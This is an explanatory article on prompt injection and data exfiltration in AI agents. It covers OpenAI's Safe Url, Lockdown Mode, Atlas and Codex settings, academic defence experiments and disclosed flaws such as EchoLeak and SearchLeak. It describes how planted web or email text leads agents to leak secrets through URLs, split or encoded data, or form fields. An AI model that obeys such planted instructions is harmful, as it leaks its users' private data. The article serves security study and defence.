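The policy also has a weakness that Safe Url doesn't share, because it is a set of instructions to the model. An attack that gets the model to treat an action as routine could also get it to act without the user's approval. A limit in the surrounding software, like the cap on refunds, would apply regardless of the model's output.

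### What users can control in Atlas

Logged-out mode lets the agent browse without the user's account credentials. OpenAI recommends it for any task that doesn't require an account, and otherwise suggests signing in only to the sites the task needs. This is probably the most dependable of the user controls because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. An agent comparing washing machines can't read the user's email if it isn't signed in to the mailbox, even if a page has misled it. But the mode doesn't help with tasks that need the user's accounts, such as the out-of-office reply.

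Nolan's October 2025 Fortune article describes watch mode as a way to keep users aware and in control while the agent is on sensitive sites. Nolan's December Fortune article, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), describes it as requiring users to explicitly confirm actions such as payments and messages. Either way, the user must be present and paying attention, which makes the agent less convenient.

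OpenAI also advises people to give narrow instructions and avoid requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". A request that broad makes almost any instruction in an email look like part of the job. A specific task gives the agent something to compare the instruction with, but OpenAI acknowledges that this doesn't eliminate the risk. In its own demonstration, the agent was misled even though its task, drafting an out-of-office reply, was already quite specific.

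Simon Willison objected soon after the launch that Atlas's main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times. VentureBeat quotes him making a similar complaint about Anthropic's Cowork, that it isn't fair to tell non-programmers to look out for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection. He has a point, because few people can tell whether an unfamiliar step in a long task is normal or the start of an attack, even if most can tell whether they meant to resign.

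### Do AI browsers delegate too much?

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Fortune in December 2025 that the basic design of AI browsers is at fault because users hand control to software that lacks both strong isolation and "a clear permission model". Conventional browsers treat the web as untrusted, so they normally stop a script on one site from reading the user's mail on another. But an agent that is signed in to the mailbox and also reads a hostile site can carry information between them, and text on a page can influence what the agent does next.

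Eriksen accepts that red-teaming catches obvious failures but says it doesn't change this underlying problem. Until agents have clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow, Eriksen considers it reasonable to doubt that the trade-off makes sense for everyday users.

Other researchers emphasise how much access people give AI assistants. Srini Devadas of MIT told Fortune that an assistant needs the user's data and privileges to be useful, so tricking the assistant is equivalent to tricking the user. George Chalhoub of University College London worries that people don't understand what they are sharing, because it is so easy to import all their passwords and browsing history from Chrome. Logged-out mode offers little protection to users who don't know why they might need it.

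When Fortune asked OpenAI for comment in October 2025, the company pointed to a post in which Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and predicted that adversaries would spend significant time and resources on it. Stuckey listed OpenAI's precautions, including extensive red-teaming, training that rewards the model for ignoring malicious instructions, overlapping safeguards and systems for blocking attack campaigns quickly. Stuckey wrote that the long-term goal is for people to trust the agent as they would their most competent and security-aware colleague.

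That answer relies heavily on making the model harder to fool, which Eriksen considers insufficient. The March essay comes closer to meeting this objection, because it accepts that some attacks will fool the model and calls for limits on what those attacks can do. Test results since then weaken the case against everyday use, at least for the strongest models and for tasks that don't need the user's accounts. But a signed-in agent still decides largely for itself whose instructions to follow. People who want firmer limits can turn on Lockdown Mode, but they lose some of ChatGPT's features.

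## What does Lockdown Mode add?

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that switches off or limits features that could let data leave a conversation. OpenAI launched it on 13 February 2026, sixteen days after its post about links, for ChatGPT's Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June it began extending the setting to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

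OpenAI originally intended Lockdown Mode for a small group of users. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) mentions executives and security teams at prominent organisations, who need protection against advanced threats and can accept losing some features.

### What the setting switches off

The middle column below is based on the announcement and OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*. OpenAI doesn't explain each limit separately, so the last column is an inference from how earlier attacks worked.

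| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | How data could otherwise leave |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | In the URL of a page, or in the choice of page |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display them or fetch them from the web | In the URL of an image |
| Deep Research, including shopping research | Off | In the many pages it opens, possibly after reading the user's email |
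| Agent Mode | Off | In pages it opens or forms it fills in |
| Canvas | Users can't let the code it generates use the network | In requests made by that code |
| Live connectors | Blocked or limited on personal accounts; administrators decide in managed workspaces | In a message, a shared file or a request to another service |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | In the URL of the file |

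Users can still upload files and generate images. They lose some newer features, such as the shopping agents and Finances, which connects ChatGPT to a user's financial accounts.

### Reading a stored copy of a page

By default, ChatGPT requests a page from the site if the URL is in the public web index, so the site's owner can see which page the agent chose.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads a copy of the page that OpenAI has already stored. OpenAI says no live network requests leave its controlled network, so nothing appears in the site's log. An attacker therefore can't learn private information, such as a login code, from which pages the agent chooses.

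Cached browsing also blocks the simpler attack, in which the agent adds private data to a URL. OpenAI has no stored copy of a page whose URL the agent has just made up, and the attacker's server never receives the request. This protection would fail if OpenAI's crawler later visited the URLs missing from the cache, because the data would still reach the attacker after a delay. The announcement doesn't discuss this, but OpenAI has presumably avoided such visits, since they would defeat the purpose of the cache.

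A stored copy may be out of date, so it won't help much with checking whether a train is delayed or how many concert tickets are left. OpenAI warns that search results may be limited, unavailable or stale.

The help page doesn't list links in ChatGPT's answers among the things Lockdown Mode disables. If a user clicks one, the user's browser requests the page directly, even if OpenAI has a stored copy on its servers. The ordinary link check therefore still matters in Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI describes the new setting as an addition to its existing URL protections.

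### What "deterministic" means here

OpenAI says Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain tools. This means fixed rules in the software decide what ChatGPT can do, and the model's output can't change them. Even if an attacker convinces the model to start a Deep Research task, the task can't run because Deep Research is turned off.

OpenAI's written policy on when its models should ask for approval depends on the model recognising that an action needs it, but Lockdown Mode doesn't rely on AI systems to evaluate requests. Willison considers this difference crucial, since a sufficiently devious attack could subvert those systems too.

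Lockdown Mode gives up some functions to get closer to the deterministic guarantees that OpenAI called difficult in December 2025. It disables some features entirely because OpenAI can't offer strong guarantees about their safety. OpenAI still doesn't guarantee that the model will recognise an attack.

The default link check, as OpenAI describes it, also follows a fixed rule, but it allows any request for a URL in the index. For browsing, Lockdown Mode mainly adds a ban on all live requests.

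A deterministic rule can still have a gap, because it applies only where OpenAI's engineers have put it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found a flaw in another ChatGPT feature that let chat data out despite Lockdown Mode. In the desktop app, the theft didn't require a click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, and the details became public on 5 November.

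Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, concluded that AI security controls "are only as strong as the wider application environment around them". ChatGPT's first link check had a similar problem in 2023, when it worked on the website but not in the iPhone app. An attacker needed an unusual bug to get around Lockdown Mode, so the mode still has some value, but the flaw shows that "deterministic" doesn't mean "impossible to bypass". OpenAI says the mode doesn't guarantee that data can't leave, and mentions newly discovered techniques as one remaining risk.

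### What can still go wrong

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model. They can be in a cached page or an uploaded file, and they can still make an answer wrong. Hidden text in a company's annual report, for example, might get ChatGPT to leave the company's debts out of a summary. The user may then make a bad investment, even though no data left the conversation.

Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory either. Researchers have shown that a hostile page or file can plant an instruction in memory that ChatGPT follows in later chats. Since users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, an instruction planted while the mode was on might take effect in a chat where the mode is off. Someone who switches the mode on and off should probably check their saved memories from time to time, or turn memory off.

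Apps are a larger exception, at least for companies. On personal accounts and self-serve business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and stops apps from making changes that would conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, because some employees need apps for their work. Administrators choose which apps, and which actions within each app, remain available. Lockdown Mode could therefore leave an executive's managed account with more ways for data to leak than a free account.

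OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of an action. If ChatGPT can post to a channel that outsiders read, an attacker can get it to post a secret there and then read the channel. OpenAI recommends against allowing such actions even in a trusted app, and against allowing untrusted apps at all. It considers an action less risky if only trusted people can see the result. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of sending data out, but it can still supply the private data that an attacker wants to steal.

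The help page also says that administrators can reduce outbound requests by using sources that OpenAI has indexed in advance. That option may be mostly gone. *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* says that OpenAI retired its administrator-managed sync connectors on 16 October 2026 and told customers to use the real-time apps for Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams instead. The retired connectors appear to be most or all of the indexed sources. At the same time, OpenAI introduced new content controls, including one that can exclude emails with certain sensitivity labels. These controls help by limiting what ChatGPT can read, but they don't limit where it can send information.

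It is also unclear how Lockdown Mode treats dots, OpenAI's newer always-on agents, because the help page doesn't mention them. They may count as a form of Agent Mode, which Lockdown Mode turns off, but a user with sensitive data shouldn't assume so. Locked chats, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced on 20 October, are unrelated to Lockdown Mode. They hide selected conversations behind a PIN or the device's own authentication and don't protect against prompt injection.

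### Does Lockdown Mode imply that ordinary ChatGPT is unsafe?

When Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts in June, Willison wrote that it looked "really good" because it directly targets the part of the lethal trifecta that lets data out. But he also argued that if OpenAI needs a special mode to prevent data theft, ChatGPT's default settings must not provide robust protection against sufficiently determined attackers.

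OpenAI said in its February announcement that Lockdown Mode is "not necessary for most users". Dane Stuckey, the company's security chief, wrote in June that it suits people whose risk is higher because of who they are, what they work on or the types of data they handle. Stuckey said the loss of functionality is worthwhile for them.

Willison's argument doesn't quite establish his conclusion, because a company might offer a stricter option even if its normal protection were already robust. His conclusion is still right, but OpenAI's description of the default safeguard is better evidence for it. That safeguard covers only quiet leaks through the URL, and OpenAI didn't claim that it prevents leaks through emails, apps or which public pages the agent visits.

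The default settings have also failed outside that scope. For example, the hidden path that Check Point Research found in ChatGPT's code environment didn't involve a link. It isn't clear that Lockdown Mode would have blocked it, since the mode still lets ChatGPT work on uploaded files.

OpenAI's claim is compatible with all this, because it is about how many people need more protection. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes and hasn't connected any accounts has little worth stealing, and turning on Lockdown Mode would take away two useful features, Deep Research and live search. The default seems fine for that person.

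The claim is less convincing for people who have connected their email, bank accounts or health records. They handle sensitive data, so they arguably meet Stuckey's third criterion even if they aren't executives. Attackers can also send malicious emails in bulk, so these people can't assume they are too unimportant to be attacked. OpenAI seems to have moved toward this view, since its June update recommends the mode to anyone who wants a more conservative experience with "sensitive information or connected features", a far larger group than the February version described.

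OpenAI hasn't published how often attacks on default accounts succeed, so it's unclear how many users need Lockdown Mode. Until it does, a reasonable compromise is to leave Lockdown Mode on for chats that involve private accounts and turn it off for ordinary web searches.

### The "Elevated Risk" labels

On the same day, OpenAI also introduced a warning label for people who keep the riskier features on. The label, "Elevated Risk", now appears on a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex. OpenAI says the industry's protections don't yet fully address the risks of some features that use the network, and that users should be able to decide whether to accept those risks.

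In Codex, for instance, the label appears on the screen where a developer gives the agent internet access. The screen explains what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. This is more useful than a general warning about AI, because the developer sees it while making the decision. But the label doesn't restrict anything afterwards, and the developer is unlikely to be thinking about it months later.

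OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once security advances have reduced the risk enough for general use. It doesn't say in the announcement how it will judge that, so when a label is removed, users will know that OpenAI considers the risk low enough but not much about its evidence.

### Network settings in Codex

Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, so people who use both have to configure Codex separately. OpenAI documented the settings below in May and June 2026. It launched a new version of Codex Cloud in September, so some details may have changed.

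According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on a user's own computer have no network access by default, and the operating system enforces this. In the cloud version, setup scripts first use the internet to install the software a project needs. Codex then removes any passwords or keys the user has configured for the environment, and the agent starts work, offline by default. If a malicious file misleads the agent at this stage, the agent has no direct way to send data out and fewer secrets to send.

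By default, Codex searches the web through an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This resembles cached browsing in Lockdown Mode, but Codex users don't have to turn it on. If a user gives Codex full access to the computer, web search switches to live results by default. Granting full access therefore removes several protections, and OpenAI labels it "Elevated Risk".

Codex normally asks the user before it runs a command that needs the network. Users can pass these requests to a second AI agent, which checks for data theft, among other things. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Automated review is convenient for long tasks, but the reviewer is a model, so its approval isn't deterministic like a disabled network.

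Developers who need internet access in the cloud version of Codex can limit it with a list of allowed sites. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three options, which are an empty list to fill in, a ready-made list of about 70 domains that programmers commonly use, and unrestricted access. Developers can also restrict Codex to types of request that normally retrieve information rather than upload it. This blocks many ordinary uploads, but opening a URL is itself a request to retrieve something, so developers have to rely on the site list to prevent URL-based data exfiltration.

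Willison called this approach sensible in June 2025, since access is off by default and users who turn it on can limit it to a list of sites. Choosing the sites is difficult. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* rates even a list the user builds from scratch as a medium risk, because many popular services let an attacker open an account and receive data there. OpenAI's ready-made list includes github.com, where anyone can create an account. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing only the sites a project needs and turning access off when the task is finished.

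## Which defences work best in independent experiments?

Site lists and other limits outside the model worked best in independent experiments. Written instructions to the model sometimes help, but small changes in the attacker's or developer's wording can make them ineffective. The clearest comparisons come from simple test agents running small or older models, and none of the researchers tested Safe Url.

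### Leaks through automatic link previews

Many assistants fetch a page's title, description and text as soon as its URL appears in a chat. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker plants instructions in that material. The researchers, who work at eBay, ran their own agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model that anyone can download. They gave it sensitive data and a tool for making web requests, then asked it to summarise a page.

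The experiment varied where the planted instructions appeared on the page, whether the agent reached the page through a redirect, and whether the instructions told it to send the data in one request or in four pieces. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%, though the abstract gives the probability as about 0.89. It never contacted the server in 120 runs with harmless pages, so the planted instructions must have caused the requests.

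In 95% of the successful attacks, the user saw a harmless-looking answer, so a safety check that reads only the answer would have missed these attacks. This probably applies to commercial agents too, since any agent with a web tool can make a request without mentioning it in its answer.

Lan and colleagues also measured how often sensitive data appeared in the agent's first request. Splitting the data cut this from 96.7% to 26.3%, but the agent still contacted the attacker in about 77% of the runs with split data, compared with 99% of the others. The reported figure for the first three requests is lower, at 15.8%, which is impossible under the researchers' definition because a leak in the first request is also a leak in the first three. Even so, a filter that looks for a complete key in one URL can miss a key sent in pieces. Radware's ZombieAgent had already leaked data from ChatGPT one character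 at a time.

The 88.1% figure is a poor estimate for ChatGPT or Claude because the sensitive data was in plain view, the agent received raw page text, and its developer instructions covered little more than how to use the tool. Lan and colleagues argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. They didn't test any, partly to avoid breaking the companies' terms of service.

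### Does it help to tell the model not to leak?

Rahman and Kim tested GPT-4o and five smaller models. Their agent read a web page, then took one step, either posting data to a URL or finishing with a reply. The agent had a fake secret, and its tools only recorded what it tried to do. Each trial used a clean page and a version of it with planted instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent kept the secret on the clean page and leaked it on the altered one.

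GPT-4o resisted all ten types of plainly worded attack in 20 trials of each. The researchers then kept the goal but changed the stated reason to make sending the secret look like a routine technical step. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of 160 trials, and two of the wordings worked every time. Rewording also greatly increased leaks in four of the other five models.

An attacker who obtains one working page doesn't need to be especially skilled and can do far more than one who starts from nothing. For one effective approach, the chance that at least one of three paraphrases would work was about 96%. Inventing a new approach was much harder, since 13 new ideas failed in all 130 trials.

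The table compares defences from both studies. Lan and colleagues ran the Qwen tests, with 30 runs for each defence, and Rahman and Kim ran the others.

| Defence | Model | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning not to obey web content | Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56.7% |
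| Broad confidentiality rule | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 0% |
| Same rule without its catch-all clause | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| Separate input channel for web text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% |
| Training to resist injection (SecAlign) | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% |
| Separate planner and reader | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Site list | Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Site list | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% |

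The GPT-4o agent already had an ordinary confidentiality rule, which forbade it to send the secret anywhere except one trusted site. That rule did very little, since removing it raised the leak rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%. The broad version listed several ways of leaking the secret and forbade sending it "in any form". With it, the agent leaked in none of 120 trials. When the researchers kept the list but dropped the catch-all phrase, the agent leaked in 39 of 80 trials.

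The narrower rule may not be worse than the ordinary one, because results varied between runs. With the ordinary rule, the same GPT-4o test gave 31.9% in one run and 40% in another. That variation is too small to explain the difference between 0% and 48.8%. Developers should probably include the broad clause, since adding it takes almost no effort, but they would be unwise to rely on it, because it depends on the model recognising every disguised request as a way of sending the secret.

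Training had a similar weakness. SecAlign, a published method for training models to ignore instructions in outside text, blocked a standard injection in all 20 attempts but let through about a third of the reworded attacks. Its developers had trained it on text tasks, so an agent with tools was a hard test. The newest commercial models have had much more such training, and their makers report far lower attack success rates.

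A separate model was much better at spotting the attacks than the agent was at resisting them. GPT-4o mini, asked only whether a page contained instructions to disclose or transmit a secret, flagged all 80 attack samples and none of the clean pages. The researchers had told the filter exactly what to look for and didn't try to write pages that would fool it, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's argument that filters miss the best attacks.

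### Limits on where data can go

The site lists stopped every attack because the attacker's site was left off them by design, so the zeros in the table are less impressive than they look. More usefully, Lan and colleagues' agent tried to send the data in all 30 runs and failed every time, which shows that a site list can protect data even when the attacker has completely fooled the model. Neither team measured how many legitimate requests a list would block in everyday use, which is OpenAI's main worry about site lists.

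Lan and colleagues also recommend analysing redirects, but their experiment provides little evidence for it. Their "redirect detection" defence blocked numeric network addresses, certain domain endings, and URL paths containing words such as "steal" or "collect". The path in their example attack contains "collect", so an attacker might have got past the filter by choosing another word. Tenable's use of Bing links against ChatGPT showed that following redirects to their final destination is still sensible, but this test didn't measure how well it works.

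Another of their filters checked URLs for random-looking text. In the 30 runs with this filter, the agent never tried to send anything, although it had tried in every run without a defence. The researchers suggest that the model avoided such text when monitoring was active. It is hard to see how the filter could have had this effect, because it checks a request only after the model has written it. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

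Rahman and Kim found a more basic problem with searching outgoing data for a secret. Their first filter looked for the exact text, so attackers could defeat it by having the agent encode the secret. An improved filter could undo the encodings the researchers had anticipated, but not a simple letter-substitution code, which got through in all 20 trials. This supports OpenAI's decision to check whether a URL is public instead of trying to recognise private data in it.

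The planner and reader in the table are separate roles for the model. The reader sees the web page but not the secret, and the planner chooses the agent's actions without seeing the page. Planted instructions can still spoil the reader's summary, but they can't reach the part of the agent that has the secret. The agent gave a usable summary in nine of ten clean trials. Summarising a page suits this design unusually well because the plan doesn't depend on what the page contains, whereas a shopping agent often has to read one page before it can decide what to do next.

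### A planted link on a popular site

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Maryland tested Anthropic's Computer Use, an early commercial agent, on the live web (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*). They made up a refrigerator, built a website for it and wrote Reddit posts that directed agents there. They also gave the agent a credit card number and an address.

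When the agent came across the Reddit post, it went to the website and gave away the private details in all ten trials. When the researchers gave it the website's URL directly, the attack failed all ten times. They concluded that the agent trusted the link because it came from an established platform. Ten trials is not many, but the difference is too large to be chance.

Two other attacks also worked ten times out of ten. In one, the agent downloaded and ran a file from a deliberately suspicious website. In the other, it emailed the user's contacts to ask for money or card details. The researchers had some success against another web agent, MultiOn, but the service went offline before they could record success rates.

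These rates are from February 2025 and don't describe Anthropic's current models, which do far better in the company's own tests. The attack is still useful for comparing rules about links. Safe Url might have allowed the fake shop, because it was a public website that the researchers had added to Google's index, and OpenAI's crawler could have found it too. The agent entered the card number in a form on the page, not in a URL. A list of established shops would have stopped the agent from opening the page.

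Li and colleagues recommend lists of trusted domains, backed by redirect checks. They also want agents to ask the user before visiting a new domain or downloading a file. This would make the lists less rigid but bring back the problem of too many warnings.

### How do recent commercial agents perform?

Rahman and Kim's 48 valid trials on ChatGPT itself produced no leaks. The trials used one new attack and three of the reworded ones, including the two that had worked every time on GPT-4o. The researchers couldn't tell which safeguard had prevented the leaks. With the new attack, ChatGPT refused and explained that the page contained only a placeholder, which suggests that it recognised the attack before a check on outgoing data was needed.

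Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, got a much worse result from ChatGPT Atlas, running GPT-5.5. They first gave the agent a task on a page containing private information, such as a bank account or an inbox. Then they gave it an ordinary task on a different site, where an attacker had planted instructions in a post or a form. The pages were imitations of real sites, and the tests used no real user's data.

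The researchers ran three trials for each of 50 combinations of page types. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted information into the second page. Their results add up to 99 leaks in 150 trials for Atlas, or 66%. The rate ranged from 12 of 30 trials on imitation GitHub pages to 29 of 30 on Google Forms. Perplexity's Comet browser also leaked often with each of the three models they tried.

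The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. ChatGPT only had to summarise a page, so there was no reason for the secret to appear in its answer. Atlas had to write something on a page, and the attack changed what it wrote. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5, so the rate may now be lower. But the test shows that the 48 successes may not apply to an agent that fills in forms. Safe Url might not help such an agent either, because the data leaves in the text that the agent types.

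Wang and colleagues' SOPGuard tracks which site each piece of data came from and asks the user before the agent writes it on another site. They added it to BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent. Leaks in their tests fell to zero, and the browser ran only about 2% to 6% slower.

SOPGuard doesn't prevent leaks within one site, though, such as when an agent copies a user's private account details into a public comment there. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling individual parts of a page as trusted or untrusted, and public or private. The system hides untrusted and private text from the main model until it is needed. Fixed rules then determine whether the agent may click or type something without asking the user.

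The researchers tested SPIDES and SOPGuard on 28 mock websites with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They ran 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, each five times. They assumed that an attacker could dictate a model's output as soon as it read untrusted text, so that the models' own resistance wouldn't affect the results. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard. These worst-case rates don't predict how often real attacks would work.

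With SPIDES, the agents completed between 67% and 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Each completed task needed 1.84 approvals on average, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers optimistically assumed that the user would always approve the right requests. A bigger obstacle is that website owners have to add the labels, so a company can't simply start using SPIDES across the whole web. Still, SPIDES is good evidence that rules outside the model can work with recent commercial models.

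### Checking each action as it happens

Other researchers have tried to decide case by case whether an agent's action is safe. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) gave the OpenClaw assistant a cryptocurrency wallet and real test accounts for email and chat. They ran 169 attacks on it with each of five underlying models. The success rate was lowest with Claude Opus 4.6, at 10.7%, and highest with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 29.6%.

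With GPT-5.3-Codex, the rate was 27.2%. It fell to zero when Zhao and colleagues added a filter on incoming text and rules that could block an action or send it to a person for review. In a separate test of ordinary work, these rules interrupted only 9 of 899 actions. However, some of the rules were written specifically for the resources the attacks targeted. A new kind of attack might get through, and an office with more sensitive accounts would probably see more interruptions.

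Joos and Pradel (2026) argue in *AgentBouncer* that fixed rules are often too strict or too loose for work as varied as programming. Their system intercepts file operations and network requests before they take effect, and a second language model judges how safe unfamiliar ones are and whether the task needs them. In 340 attacks on coding agents, the system cut the attackers' success rate from 99.4% to 10.6%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, but each task took 47 seconds longer on average.

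A 47-second delay matters little for a coding agent that works unattended for an hour. The remaining 10.6% is more worrying. A model that judges requests can adapt to a new task but can also make mistakes, whereas a list of allowed sites would block an unlisted destination every time.

### When is a site list the right choice?

Lan and colleagues' results support using site lists, while OpenAI rejects a strict list as the main protection for ChatGPT. Both positions make sense because they concern different kinds of agent.

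The list in *Silent Egress* had only four domains, three of which belonged to the company running the agent. That could be enough for an agent that answers questions about the company's own records, and a request to any other site would be a good reason to stop it. But ChatGPT's users might ask about anything from a village museum to a washing machine part, so nobody can list in advance all the sites they will need. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) makes the same point about search tools, which are useful largely because they can draw on many sources.

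A short, carefully chosen list of sites also reduces the redirect problem. A company can check its own domains for open redirects, but it can't do the same for every service on a large cloud platform. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can still use a listed site if they break into it or find a redirect there.

Another option is to make a new list for each task. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) built *ceLLMate*, a browser extension that uses a language model to work out which sites and actions a request needs. It does this before the agent reads any web pages, so planted instructions can't influence the choice. The user confirms the list, and the extension then checks every network request against it.

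The researchers tested this on GitLab, a site for software projects, with scripts that behaved like a fully hijacked agent. The extension blocked all 12 attacks and made browsing 7% to 15% slower. But it can't stop an agent from misusing an action that the task allows. For example, an agent that is allowed to post comments could still put private data in one.

The design also shows where site lists become impractical. It accepts a request to buy a coffee maker on Amazon but rejects the same request if the user doesn't name a site, and people very often leave the site out when they ask general assistants for things.

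A general assistant could use different rules for reading and for sharing. It could open any page in the public web index while looking for a coffee maker, but enter an address or card number only on the site of a shop the user has approved. That would have kept the card number from the fake refrigerator shop without stopping the agent from searching Reddit.

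## Are other AI products affected, and do criminals use these attacks?

Researchers have found similar flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants, in messaging apps that host AI agents and in AI browsers from several companies. Criminals have built websites to trick agents into making payments, and some advertise prompt injection tools for sale. But the companies that reported this activity in 2026 didn't confirm that anyone had lost money or data through an AI agent.

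| Finding | Product | Finder | Published | What the victim does | Data at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Security | June 2025 | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Emails, files and chats that Copilot can read |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Varonis | June 2026 | Clicks a Microsoft link | Emails, calendar entries and indexed files |
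| Link previews | OpenClaw in Telegram, possibly others | PromptArmor | February 2026 | Gives the agent a task that leads it to planted text | Anything the agent knows about the user |
| One-click prompt | ChatGPT website | Tenable | July 2025 | Clicks a ChatGPT link | Probably chats and memories, if the attacker also has a way to get data out |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Varonis | January 2026 | Clicks a Copilot link | Personal details and past conversations |
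| AgentForger | ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder | Zenity | July 2026 | Clicks a phishing link | Probably whatever the new agent can access |
| BioShocking | Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension and three others | LayerX | June 2026 | Lets the agent visit a hostile page | Login credentials |

All six organizations that found these flaws sell security products or services, so a fix or advisory from the affected product's maker is better evidence of the danger than their descriptions.

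### Data carried out in a URL

EchoLeak began with an email that the victim didn't have to open. When the victim later asked Microsoft 365 Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email as background material, follow the instructions in it and write private data into the URL of an image.

Copilot's web page had a Content-Security-Policy, like the one that fixed Bing Chat in 2023. But the policy's list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside URL on request, and the data left through that service. Aim Security also got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter by wording the email as advice to its human reader, the kind of message that OpenAI later said filters struggle to recognise.

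Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers. It said the flaw had not affected any customers.

A year later, Varonis showed that one click could get data out of the same assistant. The Next Web reports that the attack, SearchLeak, chained three bugs, starting with a crafted URL on Microsoft's own domain. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), explains that Copilot might treat text in the URL as an instruction, search everything the user was allowed to see and put the results into outgoing requests. ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for abnormal connections to Bing's image service, which suggests that the data left through Bing, as it did in Tenable's earlier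 attack on ChatGPT.

An employee who checked the domain before clicking would have seen nothing wrong. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) says anti-phishing and URL filtering tools were also unlikely to flag the link. OpenAI's exact-URL rule wouldn't have prevented the click, but it would probably have blocked the outgoing request that contained the stolen data.

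Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it only 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both used a standard formula, which gives a flaw that exposes confidential data over a network and does no other damage 7.5 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 6.5 if the victim has to click. The scores may differ only because the database didn't count the click. It probably should count, since getting someone to click is an obstacle, though not a large one when the link is on microsoft.com.

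Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its servers as well. ThaiCERT describes it as a research demonstration and says there were no reports of active exploitation.

Link previews are harder to fix because another company's messaging service makes the request. An AI company could check every URL its own agent opens and still miss that request. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the test site's log recorded a name and an API key.

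OpenClaw users can turn off Telegram previews, but they have to know about the problem. PromptArmor also asks messaging companies to let developers disable previews in particular chats or channels. This seems like a good solution because people would keep previews in conversations with each other and lose very little in conversations with an agent.

PromptArmor believes many other combinations of agent and messaging app are likely to leak data in the same way. It runs a public website where people can test their own setup and report the result. The site helps find individual problems, but reports from volunteers can't show how common the flaw is.

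### Links that load an attacker's instructions

In 2025, a link to ChatGPT's website could contain a prompt that the site submitted as soon as the page loaded. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) explains that an attacker could therefore control the chatbot by getting someone to click the link. The prompt arrived as the user's own message, so defences that mark web pages as untrusted would not have applied to it.

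A careful user might notice a suspicious prompt in the chat, so Tenable suggested a stealthier version in which the link contains only a request to summarize a website, and the harmful instructions are on that website.

OpenAI needed two attempts and 87 days to fix this. Tenable reported the problem on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI had rolled out a fix to everyone by 30 April. On 6 May, Tenable noticed that the problem was still there. Two days later, OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. OpenAI announced its second fix on 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish.

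The second fix has two parts. First, ChatGPT now uses a browser header that shows whether a request came from another website, so it can avoid automatically submitting a prompt when someone clicks a link on a stranger's page. The header can be less informative if the user opens the link from a separate email program, since no website sent them. Second, OpenAI improved url_safe, which should make it harder to get data out if an attacker's prompt gets in.

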